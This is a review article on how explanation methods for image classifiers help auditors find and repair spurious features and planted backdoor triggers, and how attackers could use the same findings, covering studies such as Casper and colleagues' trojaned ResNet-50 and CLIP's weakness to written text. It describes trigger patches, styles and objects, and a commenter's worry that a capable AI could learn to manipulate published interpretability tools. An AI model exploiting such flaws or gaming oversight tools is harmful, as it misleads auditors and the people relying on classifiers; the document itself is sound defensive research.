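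To test whether explanations find flaws that nobody was looking for, researchers trained networks to judge age from hand X-rays, detect arthritis in knee X-rays and recognize dog breeds. They added a signal to the training pictures of one class: a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They then added the same signal to pictures that a network had put in other classes. If the network switched to the class trained with the signal more than 85 percent of the time, they called it "spurious". They called a network "normal" if it switched less than 10 percent of the time for every signal and class.

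They tested four saliency methods, TCAV and influence functions. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example pictures. Influence functions rank the training pictures by their effect on a prediction.

The researchers used a measure of visual similarity to compare saliency maps, with a score of 1 meaning that two maps are identical. They treated scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the scores for the tag in the hand X-rays. The "ideal map" marks only the tag.

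| Comparison | What a high score means | Three of the methods | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious network's map and the ideal map, tag present | The map finds a tag that matters | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network's map and the ideal map, tag present | The map raises a false alarm | 0.46–0.56 | 0.61 |
| Spurious and normal networks' maps, tag absent | The map gives no hint of the flaw | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 |

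When the tag was in the picture, the maps marked it fairly well. But they also tended to mark it for networks that didn't use it, so an engineer who sees a highlighted tag can't conclude that it affects the network's answer.

The last row is harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps wouldn't reveal an unknown tag, but by their own scale, three of the four methods produced only weakly similar maps for the two networks. The engineer has only one network, so this difference wouldn't help much. All the methods did poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes, but only if the user had thought to define them as concepts.

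The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They warned one group about possible spurious signals and told the other group nothing. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation shown | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Spurious network, no warning | Spurious network, warning |
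|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the spurious network. Among people without a warning, those who saw saliency maps or TCAV rated the spurious network one point below the normal one, while those who saw no explanation rated the two equally. But the lower rating was still a 3, the middle of the scale, and a hospital that got this answer might still use the network.

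### Information that people can't see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that explanations contain more information than people notice. They also objected that Adebayo and colleagues had used a different unit for each kind of explanation, which makes the results hard to compare.

They replaced the person with a second classifier. It receives an explanation and guesses whether the network behind it relies on a planted signal. With an ideal second classifier, the average loss (a measure of its error, in bits) would be

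$$\ell \approx 1 - D_{JS}(E_{\text{spurious}}, E_{\text{clean}})$$

Here $D_{JS}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart the two sets of explanations are. It is 0 if spurious and clean networks produce the same range of explanations, and 1 if the two ranges never overlap. The classifiers in the experiments weren't close enough to ideal for the formula to hold, so the researchers reported accuracy instead, with 50 percent being chance.

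For each signal, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They used 70 of each to train the second classifier and the other 30 to test it. On a collection of flat shapes, the classifier was right 72 to 83 percent of the time when given saliency maps. On a collection of solid shapes, it was right at least 98 percent of the time. Its accuracy on the solid shapes was about the same for pictures that lacked the signal and belonged to an unrelated class, where a person would see nothing unusual in the map.

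This shows that the information exists, but not that an auditor could use it to find an unknown flaw. The second classifier was trained on 70 networks with the same planted signal, and an auditor who could assemble such a collection would already know the signal. Its output is also just a yes or no, which doesn't identify the feature. It may have detected a side effect of training on altered pictures rather than the networks' reliance on the signal.

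There is better evidence that software can use saliency maps of ordinary photographs. In *ViG-Bias*, Marani, Hanini and colleagues (2024) studied a classifier that recognizes blond hair in CelebA and uses gender as a cue. Its Grad-CAM maps overlapped significantly more with the face on pictures that went against the correlation between gender and blond hair than on other pictures. The researchers then gave only the highlighted parts of each picture to three existing programs that look for groups of pictures on which a classifier fails, and this improved the results of all three. The programs had no labels for the bias, although the researchers chose datasets whose biases they already knew.

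### How explanations change as bias increases

An auditor also needs to know how serious a bias is. In *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations*, Tong and Kagal (2020) trained five networks to tell doctors from nurses, each on pictures with a different share of men and women. They examined 200 Grad-CAM maps per network and counted those that focused on the face, hair or another feature linked to gender. They also used TCAV to score how strongly predictions of each occupation depended on the concepts "men" and "women".

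| Men among doctors, and women among nurses | Accuracy gap between men and women (points) | Heatmaps that suggest bias | Difference between TCAV scores (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 19.4 | 19% | 44.0 |
| 75% | 3.7 | 20% | 37.5 |
| 50% | 4.0 | 16% | 6.5 |
| 25% | 9.2 | 18% | 32.5 |
| 0% | 25.9 | 19% | 34.5 |

(Tong and Kagal list a gap of 2.0 for the balanced network, but the accuracies they give for each group imply 4.0.)

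The share of suspicious heatmaps hardly changed. An auditor who found that 19 percent of a network's heatmaps focused on faces couldn't tell whether the network was strongly biased, because the figure for the balanced network was 16 percent.

TCAV separated the balanced network from the others, but it measured the size of the bias poorly. The network trained on 75 percent male doctors had about the same accuracy gap as the balanced one, but a larger TCAV difference than the network with the widest gap. The scores could also indicate bias in the wrong direction. In the network trained only on male doctors and female nurses, "men" scored far above "women" for doctors (100 against 54), as expected, but also for nurses (98 against 56).

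One bias can also hide another. Tong and Kagal trained a network to recognize basketball players from pictures that favored men and red jerseys equally. Most of its heatmaps highlighted the clothing, which made the effect of gender hard to estimate. They conclude that explanations didn't save significant effort compared with labeling the pictures and comparing accuracy between groups. But that method works only for traits the auditor has thought to label.

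### Twelve planted flaws

The 2023 study in which Casper and colleagues planted flaws in a network gives the most detailed picture of which ones people find. The network was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The researchers altered a small share of its training pictures and trained it further, so that certain triggers produced a wrong label:

- Four triggers were patches. A smiley emoji, for example, produced "bullfrog".
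- Four were styles that changed the whole picture, such as a jellybean texture that turned "piggy bank" into "ruler".
- Four were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which produced "cicada".

The patches and styles worked on 82 to 100 percent of test pictures and the objects on 31 to 43 percent.

The researchers first gave 16 saliency tools pictures containing the patches. Most struggled to mark the patch better than an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using the network.

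They then tested nine tools that don't need a picture containing the trigger, because they create or search for images that produce the wrong label or activate parts of the network. For each tool, 100 people looked at ten images per flaw and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time. The table shows the average share of correct answers for the four best tools and for all nine together.

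| Tool | Patches | Objects | Styles | All 12 flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches from adjusting an image generator's internal numbers | 51% | 80% | 12% | 47% |
| Patches from retraining the generator | 42% | 71% | 13% | 42% |
| SNAFUE (natural pictures) | 29% | 77% | 10% | 39% |
| Images that maximize the class score | 62% | 45% | 6% | 37% |
| All nine tools together | 58% | 81% | 8% | 49% |

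These tools revealed objects well but barely revealed styles. Images of single neurons inside the network did worse than most of the tools in the table, at 12 and 24 percent for the two versions tested. Casper and colleagues suggest that a trigger usually activates many neurons together, and that images of individual neurons add distracting features.

The test was easier than a real audit. The researchers applied each tool to the class that the flaw produced, whereas an auditor of an ImageNet network has 1,000 classes to examine. The participants also had a list of possible answers. Casper and colleagues add that planted flaws tend to create strong associations, which may be easier to find than natural ones.

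In a later competition, five teams searched the same network for four further flaws that the organizers had kept secret. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that two teams identified the triggers for all four: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two other teams found three, and the fifth, which used SNAFUE, found one.

Both of the fully successful teams compared the flawed network with a clean one. TextCAVs, for example, measured how sensitive each class was to a long list of concepts and picked out the ones that only the flawed network was sensitive to. An auditor can make this comparison if someone has tampered with a network and an earlier version still exists. The comparison is much less useful for a flaw that comes from the training data, because other networks trained on the same data probably share it. Styles remained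 hard to find in the competition too.

### Which of these failures newer methods address

Some older methods, including TCAV and Mu and Andreas's formulas, can find only concepts that someone has defined in advance. Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, describe a method that starts from a list of concepts but can go beyond it. It names one neuron at a time in a loop:

1. Run ImageNet pictures through the network, and start a scoreboard with the five class names that activate the neuron most and five random ones.
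2. Have a language model read the scoreboard and propose a new concept.
3. Have an image generator make five pictures of that concept.
4. Run the pictures through the network, and enter the neuron's average activation as the concept's score.

After ten rounds, the language model generates a summary of the three best concepts, and the highest-scoring concept becomes the label. One neuron started with "pool table" and "dumbbell" and ended with "weightlifting". On average, the language model, rather than the starting list, supplied the winning label for 25 percent of neurons. The method needs only gray-box access.

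Zaigrajew and colleagues tested the labels by checking how often a generated picture of the named concept activated the neuron more than a control picture did. LINE averaged 0.95 out of 1, and the best earlier method averaged 0.84. This measure fails some of the sanity checks proposed by Oikarinen and colleagues, and the test used the same image generator as LINE. With a different generator, LINE's score fell but was still higher than those of earlier methods.

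A second test used real pictures to measure how closely a neuron's activation correlated with how well its label fitted each picture. LINE again had the highest average correlation, but it was only about 0.05. The labels seem to describe the pictures that activate a neuron most, but they predict little about its response to the rest.

LINE can also miss a concept. It failed to find a feature that the researchers call "graduation attire", and they suggest that none of the starting labels was close enough to lead to it. For a polysemantic neuron, it may find one meaning and miss the others. It also needs a generator that can draw the concept, which is a problem for medical scans. A person still has to judge whether a feature belongs to the class. In *DEXTER* (2025), for example, none of the five most important features for "dog sled" includes a sled.

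*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) starts from the classifier's mistakes, which connects a concept more directly to a flaw. The method needs white-box access and pictures with class labels, but no bias labels. For each class, it cuts the pictures that the network assigns to that class into patches and splits the patches' activations into about ten recurring patterns, called concepts.

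Next they take each mislabeled picture, compute the gradient, and nudge the activations in the direction that would correct the answer. If the network relies on water to recognize waterbirds, then correcting a missed waterbird should switch the "water" concept on. Correcting a landbird that the network called a waterbird should switch it off. The bias score of concept *k* for class *y* is

$$S_{y,k} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(E_{\text{FN}} + E_{\text{FP}}\right)$$

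where $E_{\text{FN}}$ is the net share of missed members of the class for which the nudge switches the concept on, and $E_{\text{FP}}$ is the net share of wrongly included pictures for which it switches the concept off. If "water" comes on in 8 of 10 missed waterbirds and goes off in 6 of 10 wrongly included landbirds, it scores 0.7. Vitry and colleagues flag anything above 0.55.

They tried this on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and on the blond-hair task in CelebA. On Waterbirds, the flagged concepts had an average correlation of 0.39 with the background, against 0.15 for the others. When they suppressed the flagged concepts, accuracy in the worst-performing group rose from 46 to 64 percent. Suppressing the same number of random concepts gave 44 percent, so the flagged concepts did contribute to the errors.

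On CelebA, the flagged concepts had an average correlation with gender of only 0.16, against 0.12 for other concepts, but suppressing the flagged concepts still raised the worst group's accuracy from 43 to 54 percent. One flagged concept seemed to represent the shape and length of hair. The method had probably found a stand-in for gender, and an auditor would have to recognize it as one.

The gradient method works without guessing the concept in advance, but it needs examples of the classifier's mistakes. A test set from the skin-lesion collection, for example, would contain no images of melanoma beside a band-aid, so the most revealing mistakes would be missing.

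Neither method solves the problem of features that spread across the whole picture. Saliency maps and TCAV failed on blurred backgrounds, and the image-synthesis tools failed on styles. Vitry and colleagues think their patches are too small to capture gender as a single concept. Lighting, image quality and the type of scanner could all be spurious features of this kind.

### Needing one flaw or all of them

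An attacker may need only one flaw that works, whereas an auditor wants to find every flaw that could do serious harm. If a network has *n* flaws and a tool reveals each with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - (1-p)^n \qquad P(\text{all}) = p^n$$

If there are four flaws and a tool independently reveals each one 50 percent of the time, it has a 94 percent chance of revealing at least one and a 6 percent chance of revealing all four.

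The planted-flaw study shows a similar imbalance. With the best single tool, most participants identified six of the 12 triggers; 98 percent identified the fork and 99 percent the sandwich. That could be enough for an attacker, but an auditor with the same images would probably have missed half of the flaws, including every style trigger.

The formula overstates the attacker's advantage, because most flaws are useless to any particular attacker. Someone who wants to get a banned picture past a filter gains nothing from a flaw that makes a classifier label forks as cicadas. If each of 12 flaws has a one-in-ten chance of being useful, and the tool reveals half of them, the chance of finding a useful one falls to about 46 percent (1 − 0.95¹²). An incomplete audit also helps, because each flaw a developer repairs protects people even if others remain.

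If an auditor uses a tool first and the developer repairs every flaw it reveals, an attacker with the same tool gains little. An attacker who picks another tool may still find flaws the auditor missed, because different tools reveal different flaws. Patches from adjusting the generator led 98 percent of people to the fork and 10 percent to a strawberry, while patches from retraining it led 1 percent to the fork and 69 percent to the strawberry. Auditors can use several tools, but showing people the images from all nine at once raised the average only from 47 to 49 percent.

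Flaws that no tool reveals hurt the auditor more than the attacker. An attacker can't deliberately exploit a flaw that nobody has found, but the flaw can still cause a wrong diagnosis for a patient whose scan comes from an unusual machine.

### When the explanation is wrong

Unreliable explanations hinder attackers less than they hinder auditors if the attacker can query the classifier. An attacker misled by a false description of a neuron might paste in an object that does nothing, but would notice this at once and try the next candidate. Only 6.9 percent of SNAFUE's pictures worked at least half of the time, yet an attacker who tried ten would have about a 51 percent chance of finding one that did, if each had that chance independently.

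This is harder without access to the target. An attacker who wants to fool a hospital's private system or a shop's camera may get only one attempt, and failure could attract attention. In such cases a wrong explanation misleads the attacker, unless they can practice on a similar network that has the same flaw.

Auditors can also use trial and error. Adebayo and colleagues checked whether adding the tag changed the answer, a test that needs only black-box access and would expose the false alarms in their saliency maps. Li and colleagues built a program that automates such checks. In one case, its first explanation was that a network relied on educational settings to recognize teddy bears. It generated pictures to test this, and those of a child playing with the bear scored highest, so it revised the explanation. It usually stops after two to four rounds. Some networks in its benchmark were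 deliberately given unusual dependencies, such as a suit detector that responds more strongly to women, which makes it harder for the program to succeed by guessing common stereotypes.

Trial and error can correct a wrong explanation, but it can't show an auditor which flaws they have missed. An attacker can stop after one successful attack, while an auditor who has confirmed ten flaws doesn't know whether there are more. A developer can also manipulate the explanations to hide a bias, as research cited by Cardozo and colleagues has shown.

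## Whether defenders can repair a flaw before attackers use it

The balance between audits and attacks depends partly on how quickly and completely developers can repair the flaws that an explanation reveals.

### The defender's advantage

Marius Hobbhahn argues in *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability* (2022) that nearly all technology is dual use, but most tools for understanding neural networks favor defenders. Other kinds of research can also favor one side. Research on walls probably helps defenders more, while research on what viruses can do helps attackers more.

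Hobbhahn borrows the comparison from biosecurity. Some researchers make a virus more dangerous to learn how to protect people from it. This favors attackers, because the virus certainly exists while the vaccine may never work. Even a working vaccine may arrive too late or fail against a slightly changed virus. A vaccine against a whole family of viruses favors defenders, since nobody has to find or create a dangerous strain to develop it. Stocks of protective equipment also favor defenders, because they are ready before an outbreak and are little help to someone who wants to cause one.

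Hobbhahn gives six reasons why tools for understanding networks favor defenders:

- Defenders can act on a finding at once, for instance by switching off a dangerous system. People who want to make AI more powerful still have to turn the finding into an improvement.
- The tools work on weak systems, so nobody has to build a dangerous one to use them.
- Developers can use them during training, before they deploy anything.
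- Methods for one kind of network often carry over to others.
- If the tools become fast and automatic, developers could respond while a harmful mechanism is still forming. Hobbhahn is unsure whether this is realistic soon.
- Making AI safe probably requires a detailed understanding of it, whereas trial and error can make it more powerful.

Hobbhahn writes that general methods give defenders a clear advantage, but that a very good understanding of one specific phenomenon may give them almost none. The post's example is a study of grokking, in which a network starts to generalize long after it has memorized its training data. Others might use that study to speed up training. Hobbhahn still thinks it was right to publish it, but notes that researchers can share risky results with a select group instead.

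In the comments, the grokking study's author replied that such work was the least worrying kind because it dealt with toy models. Peter S. Park objected more broadly that a tool can do more harm than good if it reveals little and the AI is very capable and poorly secured. An AI trained on the internet could also read about a published tool and learn to manipulate it. Park agreed with the sixth reason but doubted that the other five would hold for the tools available when such an AI exists, and suggested keeping good tools offline. Another commenter pointed out that Hobbhahn was worried about research that speeds up AI progress, while Park was worried about an AI that turns the tools against people.

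The argument needs some adjustment for image classifiers, because neither threat involves a person trying to fool one. The first reason partly reverses. Someone who reads that a network links igloos with clean rooms can paste an igloo into an image the same day, while the developer has to change the network and check that it still works. The third reason carries over well, because a developer can examine a classifier before any attacker has access to it. Researchers can test the sixth by comparing repairs that use explanations with repairs that don't.

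### Deleting neurons that respond to text

One simple repair is to find the neurons that respond to a spurious feature and delete them. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, tried this with MILAN, their program for describing neurons in ordinary language. MILAN collects the 15 pictures that activate a neuron most and marks the regions where it fires. A captioning model proposes phrases for what these regions have in common, and the program gives each phrase *d* a score:

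$$\text{score}(d) = \log p(d \mid E) - 0.2 \, \log p(d)$$

Here $p(d \mid E)$ is the estimated probability that a person would use the phrase *d* for the marked regions *E*, and $p(d)$ is the probability that they would use it for any neuron. The second term raises the score of rarer phrases, which favors specific descriptions over vague ones.

Suppose a neuron fires for grass near animals. People would describe its regions as "animals" with probability 0.10 and as "grass near animals" with probability 0.08. For neurons in general, these probabilities are 0.05 and 0.0001. With natural logarithms, "animals" scores −1.70 and "grass near animals" scores −0.68, so MILAN picks the more specific phrase.

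To estimate these probabilities, Hernandez and colleagues collected 60,000 descriptions of about 20,000 units in seven networks. On networks it had not learned from, MILAN scored 0.31 to 0.38 on a measure of similarity to people's descriptions, compared with 0.21 to 0.25 for Network Dissection and 0.01 to 0.03 for Mu and Andreas's formulas. MILAN still made mistakes that could mislead an auditor. It described one neuron that responded to food, instruments and animals as "noodle dishes", and it left cupcakes out of its description of a neuron that responded to dog faces and cupcakes.

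To test the repair, the researchers trained a ResNet-18 on ten ImageNet classes with 1,000 pictures each. Half the pictures had the correct class name printed in the top-left corner, so the network could learn to rely on the text. Every test picture carried a random class name, usually the wrong one. The network classified 58.8 percent of them correctly, compared with 69.9 percent on non-spurious data.

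MILAN described 300 of the 1,024 units examined with the words "text", "word" or "letter". The researchers deleted these units one at a time, starting with those that mattered least to accuracy on the validation pictures. Deleting 13 raised accuracy on the test pictures by 4.9 points, to 63.7 percent, which closed about 44 percent of the gap. Accuracy rose by less than one point when they chose from all the units without using the descriptions, so the descriptions helped them find the right units.

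The researchers needed pictures with misleading text to know to stop at 13. Without such pictures, the gain was 3.1 points, which is a better estimate of what a developer could achieve before seeing an attack. Some units that MILAN didn't link to text may also have carried information about text, which would explain why the repair was only partial.

Another experiment suggests that some units can be removed with little loss of accuracy. When Hernandez and colleagues deleted units from a ResNet-18 trained on all of ImageNet, deleting those whose descriptions combined very different things reduced accuracy less than deleting random units. Mu and Andreas had found that such units make a network easier to fool, so deleting them might deprive attackers of some options. But the experiment measured only accuracy on ordinary pictures, not resistance to attack.

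### Checking a repair that someone has already made

Explanations can also show that a repair hasn't fully worked. To protect people's privacy, other researchers had blurred the faces in ImageNet and trained 12 networks on the blurred pictures. Hernandez and colleagues used MILAN to compare these networks with networks trained on the original pictures. They searched the descriptions for words such as "face" and "nose" and then inspected the matching neurons by hand.

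Training networks on blurred pictures did not stop them from learning about faces, so developers could not rely on blurring to prevent it. Researchers found 142 face neurons in these networks, which still responded to unblurred faces, compared with 213 in ordinary networks. Some appeared to respond more to women's faces or to Asian faces.

The exact counts depend on MILAN's descriptions, which could have missed some face neurons. Finding a neuron that responds to women's faces also doesn't prove that the network's answers are biased.

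### Retraining the last layer

Instead of deleting units, a developer can change how much each class relies on them. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, did this for 357 ImageNet classes with at least one known spurious feature. They extended Singla and Feizi's procedure to all of ImageNet and used the units that people had marked as spurious to score each picture:

$$\text{spuriosity}(x) = \frac{1}{|S_c|} \sum_{i \in S_c} \frac{r_i(x) - \mu_{ic}}{\sigma_{ic}}$$

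Here $S_c$ is the set of spurious units for class *c*, and $r_i(x)$ is the activation of unit *i* on picture *x*. The formula subtracts the unit's average for the class, $\mu_{ic}$, from this activation and divides the result by the unit's standard deviation, $\sigma_{ic}$. Suppose the only spurious unit for "otter" responds to water, with an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. A picture with an activation of 1 then scores −1.5 and probably shows an otter on land.

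For each class, Wang and colleagues compared accuracy on the ten highest-scoring and the ten lowest-scoring validation pictures. All 89 models they tested did worse when the spurious features were absent, by 10 to 30 percentage points. The models also tended to do poorly on the same classes, with an average correlation of 0.69. This supports the idea that many flaws come from the shared training data.

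To repair five of the models, the researchers retrained only the last layer, using the 100 lowest-scoring training pictures from each class. This took minutes on a single graphics processor, reduced the gap to below 5 points and lowered overall accuracy by 1 to 3 points. Retraining on random pictures didn't close the gap. Neither did retraining on pictures that the model had misclassified, which also lowered accuracy more. For this kind of flaw, the explanation provided useful information that the model's errors alone did not.

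The improvement may still overstate how well the repair would stop an attacker. Part of the gap closed because accuracy fell on pictures that contained the spurious features. The test also measured whether a model recognizes an otter without water. An attacker might instead add water to a picture of something else, and the repair might not help as much against that.

Wang and colleagues also show that deleting a unit can be a poor repair, because 63.8 percent of the spurious features they found are core features of another class. For example, a unit for flowers is spurious for "monarch butterfly" but essential for "daisy". Deleting the unit affects both classes, whereas retraining the last layer can reduce the unit's weight for butterflies and keep it for daisies.

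### Removing a feature from a vision transformer

Neurons in vision transformers often respond to more unrelated concepts than those in convolutional networks, which makes them harder to delete safely. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) addresses this with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. In every layer, people rated these features easier to interpret than the original neurons.

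The method then traces which features in earlier layers contribute to the answer. It estimates the importance of a connection from feature *u* to a later feature *d* as

$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d} \cdot \frac{\partial d}{\partial u} \cdot (u - u')$$

where *m* is the class score relative to the average of all classes and $u'$ is the usual activation of *u*. Suppose a graffiti feature is 3 above its usual level, each unit of it adds 0.5 to a "freight car" feature, and each unit of that adds 2 to the class score. The connection's importance is 3 × 0.5 × 2 = 3. The most important features and their connections form what researchers call a circuit.

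The researchers applied this to seven ImageNet classes with spurious features that Neuhaus and colleagues had identified. For each class, they traced the circuit for a single picture and deleted the spurious feature they found in it. On Neuhaus and colleagues' test, which uses pictures containing only the spurious feature, the average score rose from 0.854 to 0.904 out of 1. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 84.9 to 84.8 percent. SpuFix, which requires analyzing each class's full training set, reached 0.917 with the same loss of accuracy.

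A developer who learns of a flaw from one misclassified picture might therefore be able to repair it quickly and with few resources. However, the researchers already knew that these classes had spurious features, and a person had to recognize the right one in each circuit. The result shows how well the repair works once someone has found the flaw, but it doesn't measure how often the method would reveal a new one.

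### Training against attacks

Developers can also try to make a classifier resist attacks that nobody has described yet. Adversarial training does this by attacking the network throughout its training:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \right]$$

For each picture *x* with label *y*, the program looks for the noise δ within the size limit ε that most increases the network's error ℓ. It then adjusts the weights θ to reduce that error and repeats the process.

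This procedure doesn't require explanation methods, but there is a mathematical reason they might help. In *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020) considered heatmaps whose values add up to the class score. Suppose the correct class scores 8 and a wrong class scores 2. To change the label, an attacker has to close the gap of 6, so the values in the two classes' heatmaps must change by at least 6 in total, or 3 per map on average. A network whose heatmaps change little under noise should therefore be hard to fool with noise.

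Boopathy and colleagues trained networks to keep these heatmaps stable, then tested them on a version of ImageNet with fewer classes, using noise about ten times stronger than in training. Their networks classified 28 percent of the altered pictures correctly, compared with 7 percent for networks given standard adversarial training. On unaltered pictures, they were right only 66 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent. A developer using this method would therefore get better protection against an unusually strong attack but many more errors in everyday use.

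*Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined the two approaches with a much smaller loss of accuracy. The method trains the network so that its answers and Grad-CAM maps stay stable under noise. It also trains each map to match a guide meant to mark the important parts of the picture. To avoid paying people to draw these guides, the researchers used a grayscale copy of the picture, which brings out edges and contrast.

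The tests used four collections of photographs and pictures from four camera-trap sites. Compared with ordinary training, the method raised accuracy on unaltered pictures in five of the eight tests and lowered it by at most 1.1 points in the others. The next table gives accuracy under pixel noise for four of the tests and includes versions of the method with one part removed.

| Pictures | Ordinary training | Full method | Without heatmap guides | Without the adversarial part |
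|---|---|---|---|---|
| LabelMe photographs | 4.2% | 55.7% | 55.7% | 11.3% |
| SUN09 photographs | 7.0% | 52.2% | 55.2% | 7.4% |
| Camera-trap site 38 | 9.8% | 54.5% | 54.3% | 36.2% |
| Camera-trap site 100 | 12.1% | 55.3% | 62.4% | 26.6% |

Most of the protection came from the adversarial part. Across all eight tests, the version without heatmap guides averaged 58.1 percent under attack and the full method averaged 56.5 percent, so steering the heatmaps toward the guides didn't make the networks harder to fool. The version without guides still used explanations to some extent, because it kept its heatmaps stable.

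Chen and colleagues recommend the guides mainly for uses where people need to check the network's reasoning. Even this benefit was inconsistent. When the researchers removed the highlighted regions, the guides increased the drop in the network's confidence in only four of the eight tests. Better guides might help more, since accuracy on one unfamiliar set of photographs rose from 39 to 45 percent when people marked the important regions.

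These results are evidence against the claim that defenders need explanations, at least for pixel noise. But training against pixel noise may leave a network exposed to visible changes, such as added objects. Wang and colleagues found that adversarially trained models were less accurate without the usual spurious features than their accuracy with those features would predict, and Song and colleagues' results also suggest this weakness. Developers can train on feature-level patches too, but only if they anticipate that kind of attack.

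### Owners and users of a shared encoder

All of these repairs assume that a developer can change at least part of the model. But many products use a public encoder such as CLIP, and their developers and users may have little control over it. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) warns that many systems can inherit a flaw in such a model. For example, a flawed medical encoder could cause misdiagnoses in several tools from different companies.

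CLIP tends to trust written words over objects, and what people can do about this depends on how much control they have over the model. Someone who can alter the encoder can use *Dyslexify*, which measures how much each attention head focuses on text, then switches off the heads that focus on it most. It keeps a head if switching it off doesn't help, and stops before accuracy on ordinary pictures falls by one percentage point. Switching off at most 10.1 percent of the heads raised accuracy on one set of pictures with misleading text by up to 22 points. Accuracy on ordinary pictures usually fell by no more than a point, but one model lost 1.7 points on pictures of aircraft.

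Someone who can't alter the encoder can sometimes work around the flaw. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes two earlier repairs that do this. One transforms the encoder's output. The other, Defense-Prefix, inserts a learned token before each class name and leaves the model's weights unchanged. A company that trains its own last layer on top of a shared encoder could also use Wang and colleagues' approach, which changes only that layer. A customer who only uploads pictures to a finished product has to wait for the company to act.

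A single repair to a shared encoder could protect many products if developers install it. *Dyslexify* provides repaired versions of CLIP that can replace the originals, but releasing them doesn't change the copies people already use. The repaired versions are also worse at reading text, so a company that needs to recognize signs or documents has a reason to keep the flawed one. The paper recommends the repaired versions for uses where the risk of manipulation outweighs the value of reading text.

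### How long flaws last

OpenAI's researchers publicized the weakness to written words in 2021. In November 2026, Liu and colleagues were still developing a repair for it in five versions of CLIP. Their method improved accuracy on pictures with misleading text by up to 46.9 percent and lowered it by at most 1 percent on ordinary ones. A variant reduces this loss further by acting on a head only when its output is much stronger than usual for pictures without text. Attackers have therefore had more than five years to exploit the weakness in public models, and anyone with a pen can do so. These dates don't show how many products still contain the flaw.

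Suppressing the heads that read text can protect against words that no attacker has tried yet, like Hobbhahn's vaccine against a family of viruses. Most of the other repairs protect against only one specific attack. Deleting the graffiti feature makes a network less likely to mislabel images as freight cars, but an attacker can still add a water jet to get the label "fireboat". A repair can also introduce new errors, as Anders and colleagues found when they filtered out shirt collars.

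A repair for one social bias can likewise leave another in place. Repairs to classifiers of hair color in CelebA usually target gender bias. When Wang and colleagues refitted the last layer of a network for this task, they found units that responded to faces instead of hair. The pictures that activated such a unit most seemed to show people of a different race from those that activated it least. A classifier that no longer used gender could therefore still mislabel blond people with brown skin, and an auditor who compared only men and women might not notice.

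## How researchers have weighed benefit and risk when releasing methods

Repairs to classifiers are often slow and partial, so researchers who publish an explanation method have to expect attackers to read about it while many classifiers still have the flaws it reveals. Since 2020, machine-learning conferences have asked authors to discuss such risks in an impact statement, which covers a paper's possible benefits and harms to society.

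### What conferences ask of authors

NeurIPS made these statements compulsory in 2020. Authors had to discuss the ethical aspects and future consequences of their work, both good and bad. In 2021 the organizers replaced the section with a checklist that authors attach to the paper. ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, encourages authors to add an ethics statement.

*DEXTER*, which presents a program that writes reports on what a classifier relies on, includes the full 2025 NeurIPS checklist with its authors' answers. NeurIPS asks authors whether they discuss both positive and negative effects on society. They can answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable", and should explain either of the last two. The guidelines tell them to consider harms in three situations: when the technology works as intended, when people use it as intended but it gives wrong results, and when someone misuses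 it. With an explanation method, wrong results could mislead an auditor, and an attacker could misuse a correct explanation.

Under the guidelines, authors don't have to discuss every remote possibility of harm. For example, someone who improves image generators could reasonably mention deepfakes, but someone who finds a general way to train networks faster doesn't need to. Most explanation methods are also general tools, but researchers who use one to build adversarial examples in the same paper have demonstrated a direct route to harm.

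NeurIPS also suggests that authors can reduce harm by limiting who can obtain a model (gated release), publishing defenses along with attacks, or setting up ways to monitor misuse.

A separate question covers safeguards for "data or models that have a high risk for misuse", such as usage rules, restricted access or safety filters. An explanation method is usually neither data nor a model, so authors can answer "not applicable" even if their method would help attackers. A 2026 paper on a program that repeatedly proposes and tests labels for neurons gives this answer, on the grounds that it releases no data or models. *DEXTER* answers "yes", but its safeguard is a filter for indecent pictures that the image generator might produce.

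### What the authors wrote

The table compares the statements in nine papers, most of them described in earlier sections. Two of the methods have not been described yet. One, from 2024, retrains an existing network so that a single weighted sum of the input's values can explain each decision. The other, from 2025, changes one word in a language model's prompt, finds the layer at which the model starts to process the two versions differently, and arranges the results as a tree of concepts. The nine papers are not a systematic sample, so they can't show how common each kind of statement is.

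| Method | Benefit named | Risk named | Safeguard offered | Code or data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mu and Andreas, formulas for neurons (2020) | Finding spurious features and bias | Missing concepts, too much trust in the formulas | Caution in high-stakes uses | Public |
| Singla and Feizi, catalogue of spurious features (2021) | Debugging, more reliable models | None foreseen | None | Public |
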